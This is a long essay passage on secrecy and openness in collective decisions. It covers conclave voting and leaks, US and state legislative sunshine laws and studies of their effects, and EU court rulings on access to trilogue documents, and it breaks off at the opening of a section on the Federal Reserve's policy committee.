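The cardinals check one another's work during the election. Before the first ballot of each morning and afternoon session, they draw lots to choose three scrutineers to count the votes, three cardinals to collect ballots from the sick, and three revisers to check the count. Each cardinal carries his folded ballot to the altar, held up for the others to see. The scrutineers first count the ballots unopened, and if there are too many or too few, they must burn them all and hold another vote at once. Then the first scrutineer opens a ballot and notes the name, the second does the same, and the third reads it aloud so that everyone can write it down. The revisers then compare the ballots with the scrutineers' notes.

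To falsify a count, all three scrutineers and all three revisers would probably have to cooperate. If a faction of 44 of the 133 cardinals wanted to do this, the chance that all three scrutineers belonged to it would be about 3.5 per cent. The chance that all six men did would be about one in a thousand, and the faction could not know in advance when that would happen. Drawing lots is a simple way to guard against fraud without telling outsiders anything.

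These checks establish how many votes each candidate received, but not whether the cardinals had good reasons for choosing the winner. They also have to work before the ballots are burned, because afterward an investigator would have only the sealed tally and the memories of people sworn not to speak.

The cardinals also settle disputes about the rules themselves, even when their own right to vote is in question. Paragraph 33 limits the number of electors to 120, but 133 cardinals took part in the conclave of May 2025 because Pope Francis had appointed more than the limit allowed. Paragraph 5 lets the cardinals interpret doubtful points, and shortly before the conclave they declared that Francis had implicitly waived the limit. Their reading was reasonable, since a pope may change the law and Francis had knowingly exceeded the limit, but no one outside the college of cardinals could review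 it.

By Bovens's definition there is almost no accountability after the fact, because the cardinals owe no forum an explanation. When he votes, each cardinal calls on Christ, "who will be my judge", to witness that he has chosen the man he thinks should be elected. A believer may regard Christ as the most demanding forum of all, but nobody else can observe that judgment. The new pope could question the cardinals, but he has little reason to dispute an election he has just won. The cardinals also cannot hold him to an agreed programme, because paragraph 82 voids any promises they exchange beforehand about what the winner will do.

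The two-thirds rule partly makes up for this by requiring broad agreement before anyone takes office, but only among cardinals, whom earlier popes chose. Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 who elected his successor. Catholics can judge a pope by what he does in public, and a later conclave can choose a different kind of man, but the pope they are judging may have appointed most of its electors.

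The system therefore depends heavily on belief. Pattenden argues that a pope's legitimacy comes from the lack of transparency in his election, which invites people to see him as God's choice and not as the winner of a count. Many theologians add that the whole Church's peaceful acceptance of a pope shows that his election was valid. Such acceptance resembles ratification, but Catholics have no formal occasion to refuse. A secular committee that burned its ballots and published no reasons could not expect the same trust from people who did not think it was divinely guided.

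### What cardinals have disclosed since 2005

Despite the oaths, fairly detailed accounts of recent conclaves have appeared. In September 2005 the Italian journalist Lucio Brunelli published what he presented as an anonymous cardinal's diary of the election of Joseph Ratzinger as Benedict XVI that April. There were 115 electors, so Ratzinger needed 77 votes.

| Ballot | Joseph Ratzinger | Jorge Mario Bergoglio |
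|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 10 |
| Second | 65 | 35 |
| Third | 72 | 40 |
| Fourth | 84 | 26 |

Ratzinger had seemed an easy winner until these figures were published. In the third ballot, the 40 votes for Bergoglio, an Argentine cardinal, were just enough to block him. For years outsiders could not check this. Then Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis in 2013, told an interviewer for a book published in 2024 that he had received 40 votes in 2005, and that some cardinals had been using him to stop Ratzinger. He said that popes, unlike cardinals, were free to tell such stories. His account is good evidence for the figure, although he had almost certainly seen the published diary.

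The exception favours the winners, because a pope may describe a conclave as he likes, while a cardinal who remembers it differently needs his permission to reply. Leaks from cardinals have a similar bias, because colleagues who keep their oath cannot correct them. Brunelli's diarist chose what to reveal, and readers could not tell what he had left out or whether he wanted to weaken the new pope.

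A leak about the 2013 conclave caused more trouble. Elisabetta Piqué, an Argentine journalist who knew Francis, reported that one ballot had produced 116 papers from 115 electors because a blank sheet had stuck to someone's vote. The cardinals burned the papers unopened and voted again, and Francis won. The Italian writer Antonio Socci then argued that the election was void, because under paragraph 69 two ballots folded together do not cancel the vote, and paragraph 63 allows only four ballots a day, while the cardinals had held five.

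The argument is weak. Paragraph 69 applies once the scrutineers have begun to open the ballots, but they found this discrepancy while still counting them, and paragraph 68 then requires a new vote. It is natural to leave the cancelled round out of the daily total. But the episode shows the trouble a partial leak can cause when a rule makes irregular elections void automatically. Critics knew enough to raise a doubt, and the cardinals who could have described exactly what happened were bound to silence. Opening the sealed envelope might have helped, but that was up to Francis, whose own election was in question.

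The isolation seems to have held during the 2025 conclave. The cardinals began voting on 7 May and elected Robert Francis Prevost, the first pope from the United States, on the fourth ballot the next day. Online betting markets had put his chances at about 1 per cent. Roman brokers in the sixteenth century, who had informants inside the conclave, would probably have given more accurate odds. Some cardinals gave interviews within days of the election. Joseph Tobin of Newark described seeing Prevost with his head in his hands as the votes accumulated, and the Madagascan cardinal Désiré Tsarahazana reportedly said that Prevost had received more than 100 votes, when he needed 89.

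Such remarks mostly reassure people, and the Church has little reason to punish them. They may still affect the next conclave, since a cardinal who expects his colleagues to talk to journalists has a reason to be careful about what he says at dinner. He can be more confident that his vote will stay secret. Leaked accounts have included vote totals and guesses about who supported whom, but because the ballots are burned and the handwriting is disguised, nobody can prove how any particular cardinal voted.

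## Legislative committees before and after their doors were opened

Popes have kept the conclave closed for centuries, so nobody can compare it with an open one. Legislatures have changed their rules far more often. Sometimes one chamber or state opened its meetings while a similar one did not, and researchers have used these differences to estimate the effects of openness. Many of the changes affected committees, the small groups of members who examine a bill before the whole chamber votes on it.

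### Where members rewrite a bill

In the US Congress, a new bill goes to one or more committees according to its subject. A committee may hold hearings to hear witnesses. To advance the bill, its members hold a *markup*, a meeting where they propose and vote on changes to the text. They then send the revised bill to the full chamber with a written report. Committees never act on most bills, which die without any member having to vote against them.

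The full chamber can undo a committee's work, but it has less time and knows less about the subject, and House leaders often limit the amendments that members may offer. Members of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, face similar pressure. Under draft rules that the Bundestag considered in 2025, members may discuss only a bill's principles at its first reading. A committee then revises the text, and the chamber can start debating the new version on the second day after members receive it. In July 2023 Germany's constitutional court stopped the Bundestag from voting that week on a heating law, after a member complained that he had too little time to study it.

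Interest groups concentrate on committees. Few legislators will reject a long tax bill over one line about how quickly airlines can write off the cost of aircraft, so an airline that wants to change that line has to do it before the bill reaches the floor.

### Congress opens its committees

*Sunshine laws* require public bodies to meet in the open. Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, date the push for them in the United States to the early twentieth century. Congressional committees still commonly wrote bills in closed markups until the 1970s.

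| Year | Who had to change | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress | The Legislative Reorganization Act made committees disclose how members voted on roll calls, and let House members demand recorded votes on floor amendments |
| 1973 | House committees | They had to meet in public, even for markups, unless a majority voted openly to close the meeting |
| 1975 | Senate committees | They came under a similar rule, and both chambers opened the conferences that reconcile their bills |
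| 1976 | Federal agencies run by several commissioners | The Government in the Sunshine Act made them meet in public, with ten exceptions |

Before the 1970 act, House members often voted on amendments by walking past tellers, who counted them without taking names. The committee rules also quickly reduced the share of meetings that were closed. The magazine Congressional Quarterly counted about 40 per cent of committee meetings as closed in 1972 and about 7 per cent in 1975.

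The agencies adapted in a way Congress had not intended. The Sunshine Act applies only when enough commissioners meet to make a decision, so two members of a five-member commission can talk privately. Commissioners soon complained that they had stopped deliberating as a group and were talking in pairs, exchanging memos and sending their assistants to negotiate. The public could attend the meetings, but the commissioners had often settled the matter by then.

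Congress returned to closed sessions for some difficult bills, most famously the tax reform of 1986. The House tax committee wrote its version in closed meetings in autumn 1985. The Senate Finance Committee, chaired by Bob Packwood, began its markup in public the following spring. Members kept adding tax breaks for industries they favoured until the bill no longer raised enough money, and Packwood suspended the markup in April. He and a small group of senators then worked out a new plan in private, which removed many tax breaks and used the money to cut rates. The committee approved it 20 to 0 in May. The final law cut the top rate on personal income from 50 to 28 per cent.

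Packwood said afterwards that when senators voted in public, trade associations organised protests against them within hours. In private, he said, senators could follow their consciences and then tell the lobbyists that they had fought hard but the chairman would not give way. He was defending closed sessions, but senators could use the same secrecy to mislead voters.

Private bargaining did not keep favours out of the law either. The 1986 act contained hundreds of special exemptions, many worded to fit a single taxpayer without naming it. One identified Phillips Petroleum by its date of incorporation and its headquarters in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. Donald Barlett and James Steele of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* spent more than a year tracing who had benefited, and published their results in 1988.

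### Whether lobbyists gained more than voters

Critics of the 1970s reforms argue that lobbyists made better use of open meetings than voters did. James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli made this case in *The Dark Side of Sunlight*, a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article. Their reasoning resembles Kogelmann's argument about donors, but they apply it to what happened in Congress.

On this account, once markups were public, an industry could pay a lobbyist to attend every one, see which members kept their promises, and reward or punish them before the next vote.

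This is plausible and fits what Packwood described. Showing that it explains the growth of lobbying since 1970 is much harder, because several other things changed at about the same time.

- A campaign finance law of 1974 encouraged companies, unions and other groups to set up political action committees, which collect money for candidates. There were about 600 of them at the end of 1974 and about 4,000 ten years later.
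- New federal agencies began to regulate pollution and workplace safety, which gave companies a reason to open offices in Washington whether or not markups were public.
- Influence may also have run the other way, since organised groups such as Common Cause, founded in 1970, campaigned for the open meetings.

Lobbyists had also done well when committees met in private. Oil companies had kept a generous tax allowance for the depletion of their wells since 1926, through decades of closed markups. Congress took it away from the largest companies in 1975, after the House had opened its committees. This is only one tax break, but it is evidence against the idea that closed committees reliably resisted organised interests.

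Evidence from the states is more useful, because they adopted sunshine laws at different times and many later exempted their legislatures. In *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden link open legislatures to a larger system of organised interests and conclude that openness gives only an illusion of accountability. The University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry* presents the finding more bluntly.

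A larger number of interest groups does not prove that they got what they wanted. In *Does Transparency Improve Political Representation?*, Harden (2020) tested whether state policy followed public opinion more or less closely after a legislature became open or exempt, and found almost no difference. This weakens both the reformers' expectation that openness would make legislators more responsive and the claim that lobbyists turned policy against the public. But his measure covers state policy as a whole and would probably miss a tax exemption written for one company.

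### What happened when state legislatures closed their doors again

Legislators who want an exemption usually say that open meetings prevent compromise and cause gridlock. Harden and Kirkland tested this by comparing states that changed their rules with states that did not. Suppose that budgets in the states that closed their meetings were on average 14 days late before the change and 12 days late afterwards. If the average delay in the other states also fell by two days over the same years, closing the meetings probably had no effect. If it did not fall, the researchers would attribute the improvement to the closure. This assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend, an assumption Harden and Kirkland examine in the article's supporting information.

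The researchers measured how much legislation passed, how polarised and partisan the legislature was, how much policy changed, and how late the budget was. The effects were close to zero, and some pointed in opposite directions. The estimates were also precise enough to make a large effect unlikely, whereas an imprecise estimate near zero may only reflect a lack of data.

The result is hard to reconcile with the most confident claims for closed doors, but it has two limits. First, a sunshine law may not reach the places where legislators strike bargains, such as party caucuses and leaders' offices. If so, bargaining stays as private as before, and the study cannot show what would happen if it took place in public. Second, an average can hide effects that cancel out. In Stasavage's model of posturing, openness helps at some levels of trust and does harm at others.

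Harden, Kirkland and Patrick Shea studied state bonds from 1995 to 2010 and found a benefit from the same exemptions. *Is More Government Transparency Worse?*, a short summary of their article, reports that investors saw less risk in a state's bonds once its legislature was exempt. Investors want governments to repay their debts, which may require spending cuts that voters dislike, so their confidence is weak evidence that the public was better served.

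### Scoring the quality of debate

None of these state studies examined what legislators said to one another. Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Marco Steenbergen did so in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), which compares debates in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They built an index that trained coders use to score individual speeches on several questions.

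- Could the speaker talk without interruption?
- How fully did she justify her demand? A bare assertion gets the lowest score, and two or more complete arguments get the highest.
- Did she appeal to the common good or to the interests of a particular group?
- How respectfully did she treat other groups, their demands and their counterarguments?
- Did she offer a compromise, or only restate her position?

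Most of the closed debates were committee meetings in Switzerland and sessions of the German committee that mediates between the two chambers. Speakers there treated one another's demands and arguments with more respect than speakers in public sessions, who gave fuller justifications and appealed more often to the common good. The public speakers' behavior partly supports Elster's view that an audience makes people present their demands as good for everyone. The greater respect in closed sessions agrees with Madison, since members who listen respectfully are presumably readier to change their minds.

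The lower justification scores behind closed doors may not mean worse reasoning. Specialists who have worked on a subject together for years can refer to an argument in a phrase, which a coder will score as a weak justification. Committees are also smaller than full chambers and have a different task, so secrecy may not explain all the differences. The index measures how people argue and does not measure the quality of their decisions. In the German mediation committee, debates with higher scores ended in wide agreement more often, but they were no more likely to produce results that favoured disadvantaged people.

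### Publishing each member's vote in Switzerland

The upper house of the Swiss parliament, the Council of States, provided a cleaner test of a smaller change. Until 2013 its members voted by a show of hands, and finding out how a member had voted meant searching through online videos. In 2014, halfway through a legislative period, the chamber switched to electronic voting and began publishing individual votes online. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2016), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, compared members of the Council with those of the lower house, which had not changed its procedure.

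Both houses vote on the same final text of each bill, so the researchers could compare decisions on identical questions. Their summary, *Who Benefits from More Transparency in Parliamentary Voting?* (2019), reports a data set of 298 final votes and about 68,000 individual decisions. For the years before 2014, they watched the videos and recorded each upper-house vote by hand.

Bütler, Benesch and Hofer (2015) reported in a conference paper that members of the upper house departed from their party's line less often after the change. Members also abstained more often, even when the party had a clear position. The researchers attribute this to stronger pressure from the parties. Members may have abstained to avoid both voting against their own judgement and openly opposing their party.

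These votes were never secret, so the study measures the effect of making the record easy to use. Party leaders seem to have used it first, much as lobbyists are thought to have done in Congress. Voters who chose a member for her independence will not welcome this, though those who chose her for her party may. Because the study covers final votes, which come after the committee has finished with the text, it cannot show whether members also became more cautious in committee.

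### An experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports a study that randomly varied transparency in the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state. The assembly's sessions last about a month. Delegates first debate draft laws, which seldom embarrasses anyone. Near the end, they question ministers for two days, and this can embarrass the government. One minister of transport resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal. Even so, about 70 per cent of delegates say nothing in question sessions.

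The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper. They picked 144 of the 463 delegates at random, and the newspaper gave each one a page with their speeches, their questions to ministers and a scorecard of their activity, which it updated throughout one session. The researchers expected these delegates to become more cautious when questioning ministers, and perhaps to work harder on safe subjects, because party leaders might tolerate criticism in the chamber but not in front of a large audience.

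On average, the pages did not change how delegates performed. The results were different in the provinces with the most internet access, Vietnam's two main cities, where about 8 per cent of people had subscriptions. Delegates there with pages asked significantly fewer questions than those without and cut their direct criticism of ministers by more than 12 per cent, which looks like the conformity effect. Delegates with pages were also 10 per cent less likely to win re-election in 2011. Voters did not seem to react to the pages, but party officials more often failed to renominate these delegates or put them in districts that were harder to win.

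The findings about internet access are weaker than the experiment's main result, because the researchers chose delegates at random but could not randomize provinces, and only some of the delegates came from the best-connected provinces. Malesky and colleagues call these findings more speculative. In *Sunshine works*, the World Bank's James Anderson disputes their conclusion and describes the pages as an additional spotlight. All the delegates already spoke in sessions that people could follow, so the experiment did not compare open with closed debate.

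The results from a one-party state cannot be applied directly to Congress. Humphreys and Weinstein ran a similar trial in Uganda, which holds competitive elections. In their pilot, legislators who received public scorecards were 50 per cent more likely to take part in later sessions. The contrast suggests that the effect of publicity depends largely on who can punish a member for what she says. In Vietnam that was the party leadership, while in other legislatures it may be a donor, a party whip or a primary electorate.

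### The Bundestag leaves the choice to its committees

German committees have traditionally written bills in private. In November 2022 the governing parties proposed, in a motion published by the Bundestag (2022), that from January 2023 each committee should decide whether to meet in public, either permanently or for particular meetings or subjects. Public meetings would normally be streamed online. Until a committee decided, its meetings would stay closed. It would have to decide in private, so that members could refer to the sensitive information they wanted to protect.

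The research committee opened its meetings while Kai Gehring of the Greens was chair. taz's *Wissenschaftspolitik* reports that it closed them again when a new parliament began work in 2025. The newspaper found no official explanation, but it heard that members wanted to deny the nationalist AfD party a stage for "shop-window speeches". That is an argument about posturing, but closed meetings also spare the governing parties public criticism. Science journalists responded by holding their own online press conference after each meeting. At first only opposition members took part, so the journalists got a one-sided account of the debate.

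The committee became more secretive when it discussed an audit of the CISPA research centre, from which sensitive information might have reached China. According to taz's *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*, members could read the 400-page report only in a secure room and were forbidden to repeat anything from the debate. Journalists could therefore no longer rely even on partial accounts from members. The opposition obeyed but objected that the ministry had classified the whole report.

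In October 2025 the Left party's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion Die Linke* (2025) proposed reversing the Bundestag's default, so that committees would meet in public and stream their debates unless secrecy or someone's private interests outweighed the public's interest in watching. A committee that met in private would have had to publish its reasons. The governing parties instead proposed that committees remain free to choose whether to meet in public, and Particle.news' *Bundestag Adopts Tougher Conduct Rules as Klöckner Defends Reform* reports that the chamber adopted new rules that month.

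Practice still varied the following spring. The Bundestag research committee's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for 18 March marks the whole meeting as closed. A week later the digital committee opened a discussion with the labour minister to the public, according to its own *Tagesordnung* (2026). A committee may reasonably question a minister in public and negotiate the wording of a bill in private. But the majority decides which meetings are public, so it can also open the ones that flatter it and close the others.

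Austria has been debating live broadcasts from a different kind of committee, one that investigates the government and questions witnesses. news.at's *Grüne mit Antrag für mehr Öffentlichkeit in U-Ausschüssen* reports that every party supports broadcasts in principle, but that talks have failed, with the conservative People's Party insisting on protection for witnesses' privacy. The usual case for closed doors, that they help members reach a compromise, is weak here because an inquiry holds officials to account for decisions already made, and the public has a strong interest in hearing their answers.

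### What voters could see of a closed committee

When US committees met in private, the public could still see the committee's rewritten bill, its report, and the floor debate and vote. Anyone could find every change the committee made by comparing its bill with the original. The report gave the official reasons, and opponents could attack them before the chamber voted.

Voters could therefore judge the bill fairly well, but not each member's part in it. Suppose a member of a closed committee adds the line that benefits airlines, and the House passes the bill by 300 votes to 120. The record shows that he voted for a popular bill, as did 299 others, including colleagues who had fought the airline provision in committee. Voters also could not learn from the floor vote which changes the committee had rejected or which bills it had never taken up. Those who wanted to punish someone for the airline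 provision could only blame the committee or the majority party as a whole.

That matters less where people vote mainly for parties. German committees publish a recommendation that shows how each party group voted. For example, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wahlprüfung, Immunität und Geschäftsordnung* (2025) records that the two governing parties supported the new rules, the AfD and the Left opposed them, and the Greens abstained. This gives a voter choosing between those parties most of the information she needs. Party-level records would not be enough for an American choosing between two candidates in a party primary, because both may support the same bill while only one of them wrote the airline provision.

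In Germany, most committees must publish the minutes of closed meetings within a year. Parliament sits for four years, so voters can read the minutes of most meetings before the next election, though those from the final year may appear after it. The minutes only have to include the decisions and documents and summarise the main course of the discussion. Unless the committee decides otherwise, officials delete any recording of a closed meeting one week after members receive the minutes, so there is usually no recording to check the minutes against once they are published.

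## EU lawmaking talks and the court rulings on when disclosure comes too late

The minutes of a closed German committee can appear months after the bill has passed. In the European Union, people who wanted such documents while a law was still being negotiated have sued the institutions, and judges have had to decide whether publishing them later was enough.

For most EU laws, the European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU must then agree on identical wording. The Parliament is directly elected, and the Council consists of national ministers. The treaties allow them up to three readings and require both to meet in public when they debate and vote on a draft law.

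### Trilogues and the fourth column

EU laws often need only one reading, because negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text beforehand in *trilogues*, informal meetings behind closed doors. Parliament and the Council must still approve the result. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), Parliament told the EU General Court that 70 to 80 per cent of EU legislative acts followed a trilogue, and confirmed that it and the Council mostly adopt the deal without substantial changes. The man who brought the case said trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average, and the institutions did not dispute it.

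The negotiators work from a table with four columns. The first three contain the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position. The fourth contains the provisional compromise, or the first reactions of the presidency, the national government that chairs the Council for six months. Suppose Parliament wants the police to delete certain records after two years and the Council wants five. Outsiders can often learn both figures from public papers, but only the fourth column would show that the negotiators have tentatively agreed on four.

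Much of a real table is routine. The two tables in the 2018 case had many empty cells and notes such as "the Parliament is invited to reconsider its amendment". A Council of the EU (2012) table on reforming the EU's law on access to documents left all the introductory paragraphs for later.

### The case for keeping the talks private

In the 2018 case, Parliament worried mainly that if outsiders could read the fourth column, national authorities and interest groups would put pressure on its lead negotiator, who would have to decide too early where to give way. It also expected the Council's presidency to become warier of sharing information. Negotiators trade one clause for another on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so Parliament argued that publishing even a harmless clause might unsettle the rest of the deal. Parliament added that it had voted in public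 on its negotiating mandate and team, and wanted secrecy only until the two institutions had approved the text.

The Council gave a further reason in an earlier case, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber), 17 October 2013* (2013). It said that national delegations often suggest ideas, especially on technical points, before their governments have settled a position. It argued that if the public could read everything, delegations would say nothing until they had instructions, and the talks would become more rigid. Madison similarly argued that people change their minds more easily off the record, but these delegates speak for governments that may not yet have a position.

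### What the Ombudsman asked for in 2016

The European Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and can recommend changes but not order them. Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, ran an inquiry into trilogues from May 2015 to July 2016. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency* (2016), she asked the institutions to publish trilogue dates, summary agendas, the names of the decision-makers present, and the positions of Parliament and the Council. She also asked for documents tracking the main stages, a description that fits the four-column tables, to be published as soon as possible after the negotiations ended.

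Outsiders would then know when the negotiators were meeting and whom to write to, but not what compromise they were discussing. In *A missed opportunity to open up secret trilogue decision-making in the EU*, the campaign group Statewatch questioned whether the proposals were the advance they appeared to be.

Since 2020 the Council's policy has been to publish its initial negotiating mandate once the member states' ambassadors have endorsed it, as the parties explained in the EU General Court's *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025). People have mostly had to rely on the access law to get the papers written before and after the mandate.

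### Turco and the legal opinion

Under that law, Regulation 1049/2001, an institution that has not yet made a decision must refuse to release a document if doing so would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Another exception protects legal advice, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on it in 2008.

Maurizio Turco, an Italian politician, asked to see the Council's legal advice on a proposed directive about reception conditions for asylum seekers. The Council refused, according to the European Commission's *Access to documents* (2008). A lower court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice annulled it. The judges saw no real risk in disclosure. They also found that openness in lawmaking can itself be an overriding public interest, because citizens are entitled to examine the information behind a law. The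 European Court of Justice's *The Court authorises, in principle, access to legal advice* (2008) emphasises this finding. The Council could still withhold an opinion that was especially sensitive or ranged well beyond the bill, but it would have to give detailed reasons, according to a law report on maurizioturco.it (2008).

### Access Info and the names of governments

In December 2008 the campaign group Access Info Europe asked the Council for a note listing the changes that four governments wanted to the access law. The Council sent the proposals but removed the governments' names, saying that naming them would reduce their room for manoeuvre. Statewatch had already put the complete note online without permission on the day it was written. Access Info won in the General Court in 2011 and again in the Court of Justice in 2013.

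The judges required a risk that was "reasonably foreseeable" and not merely hypothetical. The Council had assumed, without showing it, that no government would dare to propose restricting openness if the public could see its name. The General Court thought the public was perfectly capable of understanding that a government may move away from an early proposal. It also found that Statewatch's leak had done no harm. The Council disputed this, saying the judges had mistaken a Commission proposal for a government's, but the Court of Justice had no power to re-examine the facts.

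The bluntest argument about timing came from Access Info, which said that openness matters most at the start, because once the negotiators have reached a compromise, public debate is "no longer of any use at all". The Court of Justice held only that an early stage of discussion is not in itself a reason to refuse access.

### De Capitani and the trilogue tables

Emilio De Capitani, a former official of the European Parliament, asked Parliament in April 2015 for the tables from trilogues then in progress. Parliament said there were too many, so he narrowed his request to justice, home affairs and data protection. It found seven tables and released five. The other two concerned the police agency Europol, and Parliament withheld their fourth column. De Capitani's challenge led to the General Court's first ruling on trilogue documents (Martines 2018, *Transparency of Legislative Procedures and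 Access to Acts of Trilogues*).

Parliament released the complete tables after the Europol law had passed. The Council and Commission argued that this ended the case because De Capitani now had what he wanted. The judges disagreed because he had asked for documents from talks that were still going on, so getting them afterwards did not fully satisfy him. He also had an interest in stopping Parliament from using the same reasons to refuse documents again.

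The judges then rejected Parliament's reasons. They held that citizens must be able to follow lawmaking in detail, and that commenting on a provisional deal is part of their democratic rights, especially since the deal will probably become law. A claim that outside pressure would distort a decision needs evidence, and Parliament had none. Parliament also could not justify the refusal by calling it temporary, because seven to twelve months is a long time and the committee reports that might have informed the public in the meantime were sometimes only oral. Its argument about needing space to think failed because its own 2011 resolution had said that trilogues were not such a space. The judges annulled the refusal but left institutions free to withhold particular documents for good reasons.

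This standard is hard to meet because an institution must support a prediction about how disclosure would affect talks before it has happened. The Council had complained in the Access Info case that such a standard made the exception almost impossible to use. The complaint has some merit, but a looser standard would let an institution withhold any paper by calling the subject sensitive.

### Two more rulings against the Council

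In October 2020 De Capitani asked the Council for papers from a working group of national officials discussing changes to the EU's rules on company accounts. According to JURIST's *European General Court rules EU Council documents must be publicly accessible* (2023), the Council withheld documents that included governments' comments and proposed amendments. The General Court annulled this refusal in January 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023) reports the General Court's finding that none of the Council's grounds showed serious and actual harm to the legislative process. The judges held that working-group members speak for their governments, so the Council could not justify withholding their papers by calling them technical. But they rejected De Capitani's claim that the treaties give an unconditional right to see legislative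 documents. The law firm De Bandt considers this rejection an important clarification.

In March 2023 he asked for 33 working papers. The Council released 27 in full and three in part within seven weeks. It confirmed in July that it would withhold two compilations of governments' comments on a package of migration laws, including one on Eurodac, a database of biometric data. It argued that the comments were preliminary and the subject sensitive, and that disclosure would reveal which compromises governments might accept.

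France supported the Council in court with more specific reasons. It said the papers showed some governments' "red lines", and that hostile foreign actors might use them to wreck the talks. The judges would not consider these reasons because the Council had not given them when it refused to release the papers. They observed that the Council could have described the contents without revealing anyone's position, and they annulled the refusal in October 2025. It is unclear whether France's reasons would have been enough if the Council had given them in 2023.

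De Capitani also wanted the Council to put the papers it had sent him in its public register, but the judges held that a request for access gives no right to that. Someone who wants a document therefore has to know about it and ask. In *List WK documents (Feb16th until March 06th 2023)*, De Capitani first requests a list of recent working papers and then names the ones he has already identified by number.

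### How late the rulings came

| Case | Request | Law adopted | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco | October 2002 | January 2003 | July 2008 |
| Access Info | December 2008 | Not adopted by the time of the ruling | October 2013 |
| De Capitani, Europol tables | April 2015 | May 2016 | March 2018 |
| De Capitani, company accounts | October 2020 | November 2021 | January 2023 |
| De Capitani, migration papers | March 2023 | May 2024 | October 2025 |

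The courts have recognised a right to see documents in time, but they have enforced it too late. In four of the five cases, the law had been in place for more than a year when they ruled. Even without a lawsuit, the talks move on while a request is being handled. In 2015 Parliament took twelve weeks to give its final refusal, between a quarter and two fifths of the length of an average trilogue.

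A ruling can still change how an institution treats the next request, and De Capitani's earlier victories may be part of the reason the Council released 27 papers in 2023. But in July 2023 the Council relied on much the same general arguments that the General Court had rejected in January. When it lost, it had to pay its own legal costs and half of De Capitani's. By then it had already made the disputed papers available on request, in September 2024, so it had nothing left to protect.

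### Whether elections and amendments make up for it

De Capitani argued in the Europol case that the EU treaties promise citizens both representatives who answer to them and a right to take part in decisions. Documents released after a law has passed can help citizens hold their representatives to account, and defenders of late disclosure can point out that voters may still punish politicians for a bad law. But those documents come too late to help citizens take part in the decision.

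In the migration case, the papers came too late for the European election. The Council and Parliament adopted the package on 14 May 2024, Europeans elected a new Parliament in early June, and the papers became available that September. At the election, voters could read the laws and find out how their members of Parliament had voted, but they could not yet use the papers to see what their own government had asked for. The papers might still be useful at the next national election, when ministers would face the voters.

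The other reply is that Parliament and the Council can still amend or reject the deal in public. Outsiders can try to persuade them then, but their chances are poor. If a patients' group spots a mistake in the fourth column during the talks, it may only have to persuade a few negotiators to change a line. Once there is a deal, the group needs a majority in the full Parliament and then the Council's consent to reopen it. The vote resembles the ratification of the Constitution drafted at Philadelphia, in that the negotiators need only stay within what the approving body will tolerate. But it is a weaker check, because the institutions that approve the deal also sent the negotiators.

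Timely access would probably help organised lobbyists more than ordinary citizens, as critics of open committees in Congress would predict. But the lobbyists Naurin studied were already writing to officials in private, so secrecy may shut out people without such contacts more than it shuts out lobbyists.

### Whether the talks moved elsewhere

The General Court told Parliament in 2018 that its negotiators could still talk freely before they entered a compromise in the fourth column. The ruling covered documents and gave no one the right to attend meetings. Negotiators who wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore write down less, or do so later, much as American commissioners began talking in pairs after the Sunshine Act.

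There is some evidence that officials wrote less down. The Council said that reports from the working group on the access law became less detailed after the 2008 leak. A July 2009 report attributed views to "a certain number of delegations" and "other delegations". The Council blamed the leak, but the General Court thought Access Info's lawsuit could equally explain the change. On either account, officials became vaguer once they had reason to expect outside readers. However, the judges also pointed to a later document whose original version named the delegations.

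After losing in court in 2013, the Council considered leaving governments' names out of its legislative documents. Its officials advised in *Drafting of documents relating to legislative activities* (Council of the EU, 2014) that there was "no obligation" to record them. They recommended naming governments "where appropriate", rather than always or never, and the member states' ambassadors agreed.

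The Council of the EU's *Evaluation of the impact of the Court ruling in case C-280/11 P* (2016) concluded that the ruling had not changed drafting practice. This is evidence against a large shift, but the Council was assessing itself by asking its own staff. It also compared 2015 with a practice that already let officials omit names. One of the officials' criteria was how far publishing the names would reduce governments' flexibility, so officials could consider the risk of disclosure each time without any change of policy.

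Access Info Europe's director, Helen Darbishire, acknowledged that the Council now released governments' names on request, but said that poor record keeping often made this meaningless. Statewatch's *Reporting on openness and secrecy in the EU since 1992* notes that the Ombudsman also criticised the Council for not recording governments' identities systematically. According to Access Info Europe's *AsktheEU.org Transparency Report 2011-2013*, the Council told people who requested documents that it did not keep minutes of all its working groups, and in one case that its lawyers had given their advice only orally. Turco's victory may have made the lawyers cautious about written advice, but a single case could have many explanations.

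Officials also have their own reasons to keep writing things down. The Council's 2014 note warned that dropping the names would mean losing institutional memory and make the papers less useful to delegations. Negotiators can have a sensitive conversation in a corridor, but they would find it hard to settle a long law in many languages without a shared text.

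## The Federal Reserve's policy committee and its five-year delay

EU judges treated late disclosure as a poor substitute for seeing documents in time, but it is standard practice at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to set a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, which affects borrowing costs across the economy. The nineteen members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks. All of them join the debate, but only twelve vote at any one time. The committee announces its decision shortly after the meeting, publishes minutes some weeks later, and releases the transcript after at least five years.

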